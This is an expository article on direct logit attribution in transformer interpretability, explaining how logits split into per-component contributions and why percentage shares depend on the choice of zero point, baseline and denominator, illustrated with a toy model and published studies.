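# What fraction-of-logit attribution shares reveal about how a model computes

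## What is a share of a logit, and how is it calculated?

Given some text, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable continuation. A logit share is the fraction of one logit that an analyst credits to one part of the network, as in the statement that a certain part accounts for 60% of the logit for "Mary". Researchers use logit shares in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs. A network has hundreds or thousands of parts, and the shares help researchers decide which to examine first.

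### From text to logits

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture nearly all language models use, each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions in the text and brings it to the current position. The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a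 non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each, or 144 heads in all.

Both parts add their outputs to the vector rather than replacing it, which makes logit shares possible. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the running vector the residual stream and described it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They also pointed out that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Standard code joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head and adding the separate products gives the same answer. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti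 and colleagues (2024) similarly write an MLP's output as a sum over neurons, with each neuron contributing its activation times a fixed vector. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the word "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole layer down to a neuron, and also for the embedding.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Llama 2 and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalized stream. The softmax function turns logits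 into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, GPT-2 small receives a sentence about two shoppers, John and Mary, that stops just before naming the person John gives some milk to. "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, while "John" has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The difference of 2.74 logits makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John", because *e* to the power 2.74 is about 15. Adding the same number to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Many researchers therefore decompose a logit difference, which is the target token's logit minus a rival token's, though the result then depends on which rival they pick.

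### Splitting the logit into contributions

Consider the position from which the model predicts the next token. Let *r* be the final residual stream there, and let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the component outputs that went into it. Then

*r* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

and this step involves no approximation at all. With LayerNorm, the logit of a token *t* is

logit(*t*) = *u*ₜ · [ *g* ⊙ (*r* − mean(*r*)) / *s* + *b* ]

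where *u*ₜ is the token's unembedding vector, mean(*r*) is the average of the entries of *r*, *s* is their standard deviation, *g* and *b* are the learned weights and bias, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Subtracting the mean, weighting the entries and taking the dot product are all linear, so applying them to the whole sum gives the same result as applying them to each piece and adding the results. Dividing by *s* is the only step that isn't linear, because *s* depends on all the components at once and can't be split into a separate part for each component. If every component's output doubled, *s* would also double and the logits would not change.

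Analysts get past this by assumption. They run the model on the prompt, record the value that *s* actually took, call it *s*\*, and from then on treat it as a constant. With the normalization frozen in this way, the last step becomes linear and the logit falls apart into a sum:

logit(*t*) = Σᵢ *u*ₜ · [ *g* ⊙ (*c*ᵢ − mean(*c*ᵢ)) ] / *s*\* + *u*ₜ · *b*

Each term in the sum is one component's contribution in logits. It is positive if the component's output points along the token's unembedding direction and negative if it points the other way. This procedure is called direct logit attribution (DLA). The formula is shorter for a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, divides the weighted component output by the root mean square of the final stream, then multiplies the result by the token's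 unembedding vector.

Because *s*\* is the true scale for that run, freezing it doesn't change the total, and the contributions add up to the run's true logit. Freezing matters only when asking what the logit would have been if a component had behaved differently, since the scale would then have been different too. In a TransformerLens check on eight prompts about names, the model's average logit difference and the value from the frozen-scale projection are both 3.552. Published decompositions are sometimes slightly off. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which applies DLA to individual features, the contributions overshoot an exact margin of 4.31 logits by 0.04, or about one percent.

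The last term in the formula, *u*ₜ · *b*, belongs to no component, and it is not always small. In GPT-2 small, the final bias adds about one logit to "John" relative to "Mary", which is large compared with an average difference of 3.55. The TransformerLens demo runs every prompt twice with the names swapped, so the bias cancels in the average. With a single prompt it doesn't cancel, and an analyst has to list the bias separately for the contributions to sum to the logit.

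A logit share is a component's contribution divided by a stated total. The simplest total is the logit itself:

share of component *i* = contribution of component *i* / logit(*t*)

The frozen scale *s*\* divides every component's term, so it cancels out of the share wherever the total consists only of such terms. Omitting the scale, a common shortcut, is therefore less of a problem than it seems. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) projected the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small onto the unembedding vectors of names without scaling for the final LayerNorm. A footnote acknowledged that the dot products were therefore not appropriately scaled, and reported that more careful approximations were complicated and led to similar plots. The missing scale would not change the ratios between heads within one prompt, but it would change ratios across prompts, because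 each prompt has its own *s*\*.

The analyst chooses how finely to divide a logit. The shares of an attention layer's heads add up to the layer's share (apart from any bias the layer has), and each head's share can be divided further. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, divide each head's contribution according to where in the prompt the information came from. They can then compare, in logits, how much comes directly from a system instruction and how much from a user's conflicting request.

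### A toy model

A model with four components and two candidate tokens, A and B, illustrates most of the uses and limits of shares. The contributions below already include the frozen normalization, and the model has no bias term.

| Component | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Share of A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Head H1 | 6 | 1 | 60% |
| Head H2 | −3 | 0 | −30% |
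| MLP M | 3 | 2 | 30% |
| **Logit** | **10** | **7** | **100%** |

Token A wins by three logits. If the vocabulary held nothing but A and B, softmax would give A a probability of 95%.

H1's 60% is a share of the logit, not of that probability. Contributions add up only in logits, a limit that *IG-Lens* (2026) aims to overcome by dividing up probabilities instead. In the toy model, the change in probability credited to a component depends on when it is counted. Suppose the components write to the residual stream in the order of the table, and we convert the running totals to probabilities after each one. A and B are level at 50% after the embedding. H1 takes A to 99%, H2 brings it back to 88%, and M lifts it to 95%, a gain of about 7 percentage points for M. If we count M straight after the embedding instead, the totals are 7 and 6, which puts A at 73%, a gain of 23 points. M contributes 3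 logits to A in both orders. Logits are convenient because a component's entry does not depend on what the analyst has already counted, but text is sampled from probabilities, and a large share of a logit can go with a small change in probability.

### Where the method came from

The running totals in that example draw on the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens applies the final unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, as if no layers remained, and shows which token ranks highest. On GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses of the right part of speech, and the guesses improved with depth. After the words "model with 175", for example, the top guess was "million" in the middle of the network and later settled on a comma.

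The logit lens measures the running sum of component outputs, while DLA measures each output separately. With the same frozen scale, the lens values for token A in the toy model would be 4, 10, 7 and 10, and the differences between successive values (6, −3 and 3) are the contributions of H1, H2 and M. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributed this partly to drift in how layers represent the same feature. DLA shares this weakness, so it will score an early component near zero if the component writes useful information in a form that the final unembedding does not pick up.

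A year after the logit lens, Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra for small transformers with attention heads and no MLPs. They multiplied out the whole model to write the logits as a sum of terms, one for each path from input to output. The shortest path runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding and tends to capture simple word-pair statistics, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of the analysis, reasoning that it can be merged into the neighboring weights "up to a variable scaling". Later work froze this scaling, *s*.

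Wang and colleagues then applied the idea to GPT-2 small, a model that people had actually used. Their task was the one in the milk sentence, where the right completion is the name that the second clause doesn't repeat. Over more than 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and two others, in layers 10 and 11, lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues first found these heads by intervening on the model. In the TransformerLens demo, DLA alone is enough to find four of the five, two with large positive contributions and both of the negative ones. By the demo's estimate, one of the negative heads makes the wrong name about seven times more likely, which is roughly two logits. H2 in the toy model, which contributes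 −3, is also a negative head.

Recent papers still use the method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it alongside the logit lens as a basic tool, although it describes the logit as a linear function of the summed layer outputs, which is true only when the normalization is frozen. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the feed-forward networks contribute positively to the forbidden word at every late layer, whether or not the model obeys the instruction. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies the largest models among these examples, five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters that carry out a long calculation correctly except for one wrong plus or minus sign. It uses DLA to measure how much each layer's MLP contributes to the logit difference between the sign the model wrote and the opposite sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, on determinant problems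 where the model wrote a plus, the MLP in layer 79 contributes 2.99 logits on average when the plus is wrong and 3.38 when it is right. A layer in Qwen-2.5-72B contributes −1.02 on problems where the model correctly writes a plus, which means that the layer's output favors a minus on those problems.

Some percentages in this literature are not logit shares as defined above, so readers should check the denominator first. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which applies DLA to 50 small models trained on a problem in number theory, reports that attention heads account for less than 15% of "total logit variance". A fraction of variance could be small even if the heads added a large constant amount to every logit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) instead counts how many components it takes to reach 90% of a prediction, which requires first deciding what the total is.

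To use DLA, an analyst runs the model once, records what each component wrote, and does some algebra. Two other techniques change activations inside the model and measure the effect. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, then reruns the rest of the model. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues used all three methods on a two-layer transformer in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026). They turned to patching because they think neither DLA nor ablation causally reveals how information flows through the network.

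*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) explains that, leaving normalization aside, the logits are the unembedding applied to a head's output plus the unembedding applied to everything the later layers compute. The later layers take that head's output as part of their input, but DLA credits the head with only the first term. In the toy model, H1 directly contributes exactly 6 of A's 10 logits. That figure would be the same whether H2 and M ignored H1 completely or depended on it for everything they wrote, so it doesn't measure how much H1 affects the logits through them.

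## What zero point are the contributions measured from?

H1's contribution of 6 logits and the total of 10 both depend on where zero is set, and the model's predictions don't determine that. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can't interpret a logit of 10, or a share of it, without knowing the other logits.

### Shifting every logit at once

The shift doesn't have to be a fixed number. Write *ĉ*ᵢ for component *i*'s output after the frozen normalization, so that its contribution to token *t* is *u*ₜ · *ĉ*ᵢ. Now add one vector *v* to every row of the unembedding:

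(*u*ₜ + *v*) · *ĉ*ᵢ = *u*ₜ · *ĉ*ᵢ + *v* · *ĉ*ᵢ

The extra term differs between components but is the same for every token. It shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the model's probabilities stay the same on every prompt.

In the toy model, subtracting B's row from both rows of the unembedding is a shift of this kind:

| Component | Contribution to A before | Share before | Contribution to A after | Share after |
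|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Head H1 | 6 | 60% | 5 | 167% |
| Head H2 | −3 | −30% | −3 | −100% |
| MLP M | 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| **Logit of A** | **10** | **100%** | **3** | **100%** |

B's logit falls from 7 to 0, and the probability of A is 95.3% in both versions. The embedding's 40% share came entirely from the 4 units it added to both A's logit and B's.

As long as no component's output is a combination of the others', another choice of *v* adds −4, −6, 3 and 7 logits to the four contributions. M then contributes all 10 of A's logits, a share of 100%, and the other three components contribute nothing. These additions sum to zero, so the logits on this prompt are still 10 and 7. Two sets of weights that compute exactly the same probabilities can therefore have completely different raw-logit shares.

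Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use such shifts in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. They subtract a multiple of the average row from every row of the unembedding before rounding its weights to a few bits, because rounding damages some versions of the matrix less than others. In the seven models they checked, the shifted versions gave almost exactly the original probabilities before rounding. For Phi-4-mini, the best version under simple rounding had four times the average row subtracted. Raw-logit shares computed on the original and on that version before rounding would differ, even though the two make the same predictions.

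Gemma 4 needed special treatment because it passes its logits through a soft cap, a function that squashes large values, before the softmax. A shift before the cap changes the probabilities, so Kadav and colleagues added the subtracted amount back just before the cap. The soft cap also makes the last step non-linear, so the contributions no longer add up to the final logit, as DLA requires.

Training doesn't settle the zero point either, at least not through the prediction error. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified the image classifier VGG19 by adding ten times the summed activations from the top left corner of its last pooling layer to every logit. This left the output probabilities unchanged. They then applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions with the most influence on a score. With probabilities as the score,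 the highlight stayed on a soccer ball, but with logits it moved to the empty upper left corner. Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss doesn't depend on it and so provides no gradient to change it. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) had already pointed out that one can change logit gradients arbitrarily this way, and left open why they look meaningful in practice.

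The 18.09 logits for "Mary" in the previous section reflect one choice of zero point, because TransformerLens subtracted the average row of the unembedding from every row when it loaded the model. With the original weights, "Mary" would generally have a different logit on the same prompt, and the components would contribute different shares of it.

### Which tokens to compare

A logit difference removes the arbitrary part. Component *i* contributes (*u*_A − *u*_B) · *ĉ*ᵢ to the difference between A and B, so any *v* that we add to both rows cancels. The total also follows from the predictions alone, because a logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, as *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves in an appendix. In the toy model, A is about 20 times as likely as B, so the logit difference is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.

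Centering also removes it, by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary or, equivalently, subtracting the average unembedding row from every row. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this in *Every Component Is a Lookup* so that a component's score reflects how much it raises the token's probability rather than its raw logit. For any set of probabilities, only one set of logits averages zero. A token's centered logit is also the average of its logit differences against every token in the vocabulary, itself included.

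Rushing and Nanda centered their logits to measure how far a model recovers after losing a head. Suppose removing a head raised every token's logit by 2. The correct token's raw logit would rise by 2, which would look like recovery even though no probability had changed. Centering removes this shared increase.

A log-probability has a natural zero as well, which it reaches when the model is certain, but it doesn't split into contributions:

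log *p*(A) = logit(A) − log(*e*^logit(A) + *e*^logit(B))

In the toy model, the log-probability is 10 − 10.05, or about −0.05. We can divide the first term among the components, but the second combines them all inside exponentials, so no definite part of it belongs to any one component. Attribution methods that don't need a plain sum can still target a log-probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that anyone who publishes attributions should state which score they explain, since two explanations of the same output can explain different scores.

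With either differences or centered logits, the analyst still has to decide what to compare the token with. To show how much this matters, we can add a third token, C, to the toy vocabulary for this one comparison. The embedding, H1, H2 and M contribute 1, 5, −3 and 1 logits to it, for a total of 4.

| Component | Raw logit of A | A centered on the mean | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
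| Embedding | 4 (40%) | 1 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| Head H1 | 6 (60%) | 2 (67%) | 5 (167%) | 1 (17%) |
| Head H2 | −3 (−30%) | −1 (−33%) | −3 (−100%) | 0 (0%) |
| MLP M | 3 (30%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 2 (33%) |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** | **3** | **6** |

H1 accounts for most of A's lead over B but very little of A's lead over C. Both statements can be true because they concern different comparisons. In the sentence about John and Mary, subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels whatever makes the model predict a name and leaves whatever favors one name over the other. Explaining why the model predicts a name would require comparing Mary's logit with that of a word that isn't a name.

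Centering avoids the need to choose a rival token, but the average token is an odd baseline. Most of the vocabulary is implausible at any given position, so much of a centered logit comes from scoring higher than tokens that were never likely. The result also depends on which tokens are in the list. With only A and B, centering halves every entry of the A-minus-B column, which leaves the shares unchanged. Adding C barely moved the probability of A, from 95.3% to 95.0%, but raised the embedding's centered share from 0% to 33%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the number of rows in the unembedding differs from the number of tokens in the tokenizer, so an average over rows isn't quite an average over the vocabulary.

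Attribution to raw or centered logits also misses components that work by suppressing a rival token. A head that lowers B's logit and leaves A's unchanged gets no credit for A's raw logit, and almost none for its centered logit when B is one token among 50,000, but it gets full credit for A minus B. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which passes credit backward from a logit, acknowledges the related weakness that it misses suppressive mechanisms, such as the negative heads in the name task, because it stops at logits. DLA does find those heads, as negative entries, when the analyst scores a name that they suppress.

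Some work still uses single-token targets. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng et al., 2025), a study of conflicting instructions, decomposes the logit of the model's top token at the first generated position, without comparing it to a competing token's logit. It sums the attention heads' contributions from two groups of prompt positions along that token's unembedding direction and reports each group's share. Such percentages depend on whether the software had already centered the unembedding, which a reader can't tell from the formula.

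### Offsets and features in Sparse Readout Prism

*Sparse Readout Prism* makes the choice of target explicit by giving every token in the vocabulary a weight. A raw logit has a weight of 1 on one token and 0 on the rest. A logit difference has +1 on one token, −1 on another and 0 on the rest. The method also allows contrasts between groups of tokens, such as the average logit of "unknown", "unclear" and similar tokens minus the average logit of several colors. This contrast measures whether a model leans toward declining to name someone's favorite color when the text doesn't give it.

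The method then approximates each row of the unembedding as an average row plus a combination of learned features, with a small residual for what the features miss. If *h* is the normalized final stream and *μ* the average row, the score becomes

score = (sum of the weights) × (*μ* · *h*) + feature contributions + residual

The first term is the shared offset, which remains in a raw logit because the weights sum to 1 but cancels in any difference between logits because they sum to 0. When *Sparse Readout Prism* plots one feature's share of a single token's score, it divides by the sum of the feature contributions, excluding the offset and residual.

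In one worked case, Qwen3.5-2B receives the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a" and prefers "bug" to "insect" by 20.37 logits. The feature contributions add up to 20.43 with no offset, leaving a residual of −0.06, and the largest come from features for software defects. In a second case, the same model prefers "verify" to "assume" by 4.31 logits after a note that nobody has checked a source. Ordinary DLA attributes 0.7 logits, about 16% of the margin, to the final layer. Within that layer, features for verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits, but features for "assume" and related verbs, along with some others, cancel most of that. Some of this cancellation comes from choosing "assume" as the comparison word.

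Across five models, the features in *Sparse Readout Prism* reproduced the top token's lead over the vocabulary average with a median error of 2%, but its lead over the second-ranked token with a median error of 34%. (Both figures add half a logit to the denominator so that near ties don't dominate.) Part of the gap arises because the lead over the average is larger, so the same absolute error is a smaller percentage of it. Even so, features that account well for a centered logit can account poorly for the top token's lead over the runner-up.

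### What to compare a component with

After picking two tokens, the analyst still has to choose a second zero point, the head output that counts as no contribution. H1's 5-logit contribution to the difference between A and B is measured against a head that writes a vector of zeros, which H1 may never do on real text. The analyst could instead measure from H1's average output over a dataset or from its output on another prompt.

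Suppose that, over a dataset of similar prompts, the average contributions to A minus B are 0, 4, −3 and 0:

| Component | This prompt | Dataset average | Deviation | Share of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Head H1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Head H2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0% |
| MLP M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **100%** |

With the average baseline, H1's share drops from 167% to 50%, and H2's becomes zero because H2 subtracts three logits every time. Shares measured from zero show what produces A's three-logit lead, including whatever the components write regardless of the prompt, while shares measured from the average show why the lead is two logits bigger here than usual.

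Comparing a prompt with a counterfactual one answers a narrower question, namely which components carry the effect of the changed word directly to the output. Suppose a second prompt differs from the first by one word, and on it H1 contributes −5 to A minus B while the other components contribute exactly what they did before. A minus B differs by 10 logits between the two prompts (−7 versus 3), and H1 accounts for 100% of that change. The comparison doesn't reveal parts of the computation that the two prompts share, even if those parts are necessary.

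With either of these baselines, a component's contribution can differ from its average even if the component wrote the same vector on every prompt, because each prompt has its own frozen scale *s*\*. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the component's output vectors and then applying the current prompt's scale to the average, but this means the reference total is no longer the average logit difference that the model produced.

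The choice of baseline also determines whether biases are counted. Applying the whole LayerNorm formula to each component separately would count the final bias once per component instead of once in total. A logit difference keeps this bias, as the extra logit for "John" showed, unless the bias contributes equally to both tokens' logits. Subtracting an average or a counterfactual removes it, provided that the analyst scores the same two tokens on every prompt. It also removes any constant bias inside an attention layer or MLP, which would otherwise count toward that layer's contribution.

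Attributions usually list the embedding as a separate component. At the last position, it depends only on the current token and, in models such as GPT-2, on the position number. If all the prompts end in the same word, an average or counterfactual baseline therefore removes most of its contribution. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for reward models (networks that give a text a single score for quality), lists the embedding as a component and keeps the bias separate. A reward model has no rival token to subtract, so the library compares each component's contribution on a preferred answer with its contribution on a rejected one. The rejected answer serves as the counterfactual baseline, and the bias cancels.

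Chen and colleagues found a case where only a counterfactual comparison revealed the constant part of the credit. They traced credit for the correct name back through GPT-2 small, and the components in layer 0 received a lot of it on every prompt. When they repeated the tracing on matched control prompts without the task, components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier interventions had tied to the task appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the inputs to the heads under study. Layer 0 appeared almost as often as before, much as a bias term would. It did contribute on the original prompts, but its contribution had little to do with the names.

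Whether to remove such constants depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Caples, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a task in which every sample is Python code. Features that indicate Python are the same in every sample, so they drop out when contributions are measured from the average but have to stay in when contributions are measured from zero. An analyst can ignore these features when studying how a model tells one Python program from another, but not when asking why the model writes Python at all.

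The two baselines sometimes agree. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalls facts, such as which sport a person plays. They centered the logits on the vocabulary mean, held the normalization fixed, and scored each layer's contribution to the most probable token, measured from zero. When they replaced a layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, the replacements contributed close to zero on average, though individual ones varied widely. Rushing and Nanda likewise report near-zero contributions from a typical head when its output comes from unrelated text. An output computed for other text wouldn't be expected to favor this prompt's answer. But the two baselines give very different shares when the same tokens compete on every prompt of a narrow task and a head always favors one of them, like H1 with its average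 of 4 logits.

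## What does a percentage mean when contributions cancel?

In the toy model, the embedding, H1, H2 and M contribute 0, 5, −3 and 1 logits to A's 3-logit lead over B, so H1's share is 5/3, or 167%. A share above 100% is hard to interpret as part of a whole. Analysts can keep every share between 0 and 100% by dividing by something other than the lead, but the shares then depend heavily on which denominator they choose.

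### Choosing a denominator

Write *c*ᵢ for component *i*'s contribution and abs(*c*ᵢ) for its size without the sign. Four formulas need only the contributions on a single prompt:

| Denominator | Share of component *i* | H1 | H2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | *c*ᵢ / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ | 167% | −100% | 33% |
| Absolute sum | abs(*c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ abs(*c*ⱼ) | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Positive part only | max(*c*ᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*c*ⱼ, 0) | 83% | 0% | 17% |
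| Squares | *c*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ² | 71% | 26% | 3% |

The embedding gets 0% in every row. Each row adds up to 100%, so a reader often can't tell from the percentages alone which formula produced them.

Only the signed shares show whether a component raises or lowers A's logit. With the absolute sum, H2 gets 33% and appears to support A, although it lowers A's logit. With the positive part, H2 is left out, and H1's 83% is a share of 6 logits of support rather than of the 3-logit lead. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest component.

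Chen and colleagues combine two of these when they score the words of a prompt, dividing each word's signed credit by the total positive credit. Under the same rule, the shares of H1, H2 and M are 83%, −50% and 17%. They add up to 50% because H2 cancels half of the push toward A.

A share of variance needs many prompts, since it concerns how much the total changes from one prompt to the next. The variance of a sum includes a covariance term for every pair of components:

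Var(Σᵢ *c*ᵢ) = Σᵢ Var(*c*ᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

Suppose that on some set of prompts the embedding and M contribute constant amounts, H1's contribution has a variance of 4, and H2 cancels half of every change in H1's contribution. H2's variance is then 1, the covariance is −2, and the total's variance is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. A component's "share of variance" could mean any of three things here. Dividing each component's variance by the total's gives H1 400% and H2 100%. Dividing by the sum of the separate variances instead gives 80% and 20%, but ignores the covariance. Dividing each component's covariance with the total by the total's variance gives 200% and −100%, which add up to 100% because this method splits every covariance term equally between the two components involved.

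### When the total is close to zero

The cancellation ratio measures how much of the pushing cancels out:

cancellation ratio = Σᵢ abs(*c*ᵢ) / abs(Σᵢ *c*ᵢ)

The ratio is 9/3 = 3 for A's lead over B and 16/10 = 1.6 for A's raw logit. It equals 1 when all the contributions have the same sign, and it has no upper limit. Multiplying a component's absolute share by this ratio gives the size of its signed share, so H1's 56% becomes 167%.

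Signed shares therefore grow without limit as the total approaches zero. The table below changes only H2's contribution:

| H2's contribution | A's lead over B | Cancellation ratio | H1's signed share | H1's absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 3 | 167% | 56% |
| −5 | 1 | 11 | 500% | 45% |
| −5.9 | 0.1 | 119 | 5,000% | 42% |
| −6.1 | −0.1 | 121 | −5,000% | 41% |

H1 contributes 5 logits in every row. Between the last two rows, a 0.2-logit change in another component moves H1's share from 5,000% to −5,000%. The sign flips because B now has the higher logit, so a component that favors A gets a negative share.

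Contributions can cancel much more heavily in real models than in the toy. *Through the Looking Glass* splits a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture into 46,080 parts, each a single neuron or one channel of an attention head (one of the numbers in the head's internal output). For a typical prediction, the contributions against the predicted token add up to 20 times the net contribution, so the positive contributions add up to 21 times the net and the cancellation ratio is about 41. Across 18 models, the median for contributions against the predicted token is 7 times the net, which gives a ratio of about 15.

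With that much cancellation, the denominator determines how many components seem to matter. Across 115 predictions in *Through the Looking Glass*, the median number of components needed to reach 90% of the total is 53 with the signed sum, 11,974 with the positive part and 23,971 with the absolute sum. The count also rises in the toy model, where one component (H1) passes 90% of the 3-logit lead, two (H1 and M) pass 90% of the 6 logits of support, and three (H1, H2 and M) are needed to reach 90% of the 9 absolute logits.

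*Through the Looking Glass* prefers the signed count and regards the opposing contributions as a side effect of moving data between layers. One of its experiments supports keeping the sign when ranking components. Removing the top 64 components by signed contribution lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.5 times the average change in the other tokens' logits. The ratio was only 3.2 when the top 64 by absolute size were removed, because that list includes components that lower the predicted token's logit.

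But the 53 components supply only about 4% of the positive contributions to a prediction. They add up to 0.9 times the net contribution, while all the positive contributions add up to about 21 times the net. The running total climbs far past 100% as more positive components are added, and the negative ones then bring it back down. This is also why raising the threshold from 90% to 99% adds only 16% to 25% more components in the models where *Through the Looking Glass* tried it.

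Two methods change the formula to keep shares from becoming very large. In one, Chen and colleagues trace credit back through the layers, where one inflated share would inflate the next, so they set a floor on the size of the denominator at 0.8 times the absolute sum. No share can then exceed 125% in size. In the toy model the floor is 7.2, so H1, H2 and M get 69%, −42% and 14%, which add up to 42%. The floor applies whenever the cancellation ratio is above 1.25, as it is even for A's raw logit.

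*TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents, deals with the same instability by weighting each head in proportion to *e* to the power of its contribution. These weights are always positive and add up to 100%. H1 and H2, which contribute 6 and −3 to A's logit, would have weights of 99.99% and 0.01%. The weights are stable, but a head that pushes against A gets a tiny share of the credit for A.

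### Grouping components and averaging over prompts

Merging H1 and H2 into one attention layer gives a single contribution of 5 − 3 = 2 logits. Attention's signed share is 67% with or without merging. Its absolute share falls from 89% (8 of 9 logits) to 67% (2 of 3), because the heads now cancel before the absolute value is taken. Its share of the positive part also falls, from 83% to 67%, and the cancellation ratio drops from 3 to 1.

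A group's signed share is the sum of its members' signed shares because contributions add. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed in every case they studied that the heads' contributions to the logit difference sum exactly to their layer's contribution. Absolute shares and cancellation ratios, however, are meaningful only when the level of detail is stated. The ratio of 41 comes from single neurons and channels, and merging them into whole heads and layers could not raise it.

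For attention, the finest level is also partly arbitrary. Mixing the channels inside a head and undoing the mixing in the head's output matrix leaves the head's output and its contribution unchanged, but changes the contributions of the individual channels and the absolute sum.

Averages over prompts cause a similar problem. Suppose 99 prompts have the toy model's contributions and one is a near tie, with H2 at −5.9 and a lead of 0.1. H1's share is 167% on each of the 99 and 5,000% on the near tie, for a mean of 215%. H1's mean contribution is 5 logits and the mean lead is 2.97, so its share of the means is 168%. The two figures differ because the share of the means weights each prompt by its total:

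share of the means = Σₚ (total on prompt *p* × share on prompt *p*) / Σₚ (total on prompt *p*)

A near tie gets almost no weight in this formula, but it can dominate a plain mean of shares.

The gap widens when the totals have different signs. On the counterfactual prompt from the previous section, H1 contributes −5 to a lead of −7, or 71%. The mean of 167% and 71% is 119%. But H1's contributions of 5 and −5 average zero, so its share of the means is 0%. Neither number shows that H1 favors A on one prompt and B on the other.

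### Shares in three published studies

*Semantic Gravity Wells* reports contributions in logits, and converting them to shares would obscure its result. The averages below are contributions to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts where the model would give the word at least 80% of the time without the instruction:

| Last layer | Model obeys | Model uses the word |
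|---|---|---|
| MLP contribution | +9.66 | +12.43 |
| Attention contribution | −1.18 | −0.78 |
| Sum | 8.48 | 11.65 |
| MLP's signed share | 114% | 107% |
| MLP's absolute share | 89% | 94% |
| MLP's share of the positive part | 100% | 100% |

The MLP raises the word's logit more when the model fails, but its signed share is lower because attention lowers the logit less. Its absolute share is higher, and its share of the positive part doesn't change. The difference is clearer in logits, where the layer's net contribution to the word is 3.17 higher in failures, with 2.77 from the MLP and 0.40 from attention. The shares describe only one layer's average contribution, and the word's full logit also depends on the embedding and 27 other layers.

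*Who is In Charge?* does compute shares. If *C*_A and *C*_B are the attention heads' total contributions from the tokens of two conflicting instructions, the first instruction's share is

*S*_A = *C*_A / (*C*_A + *C*_B)

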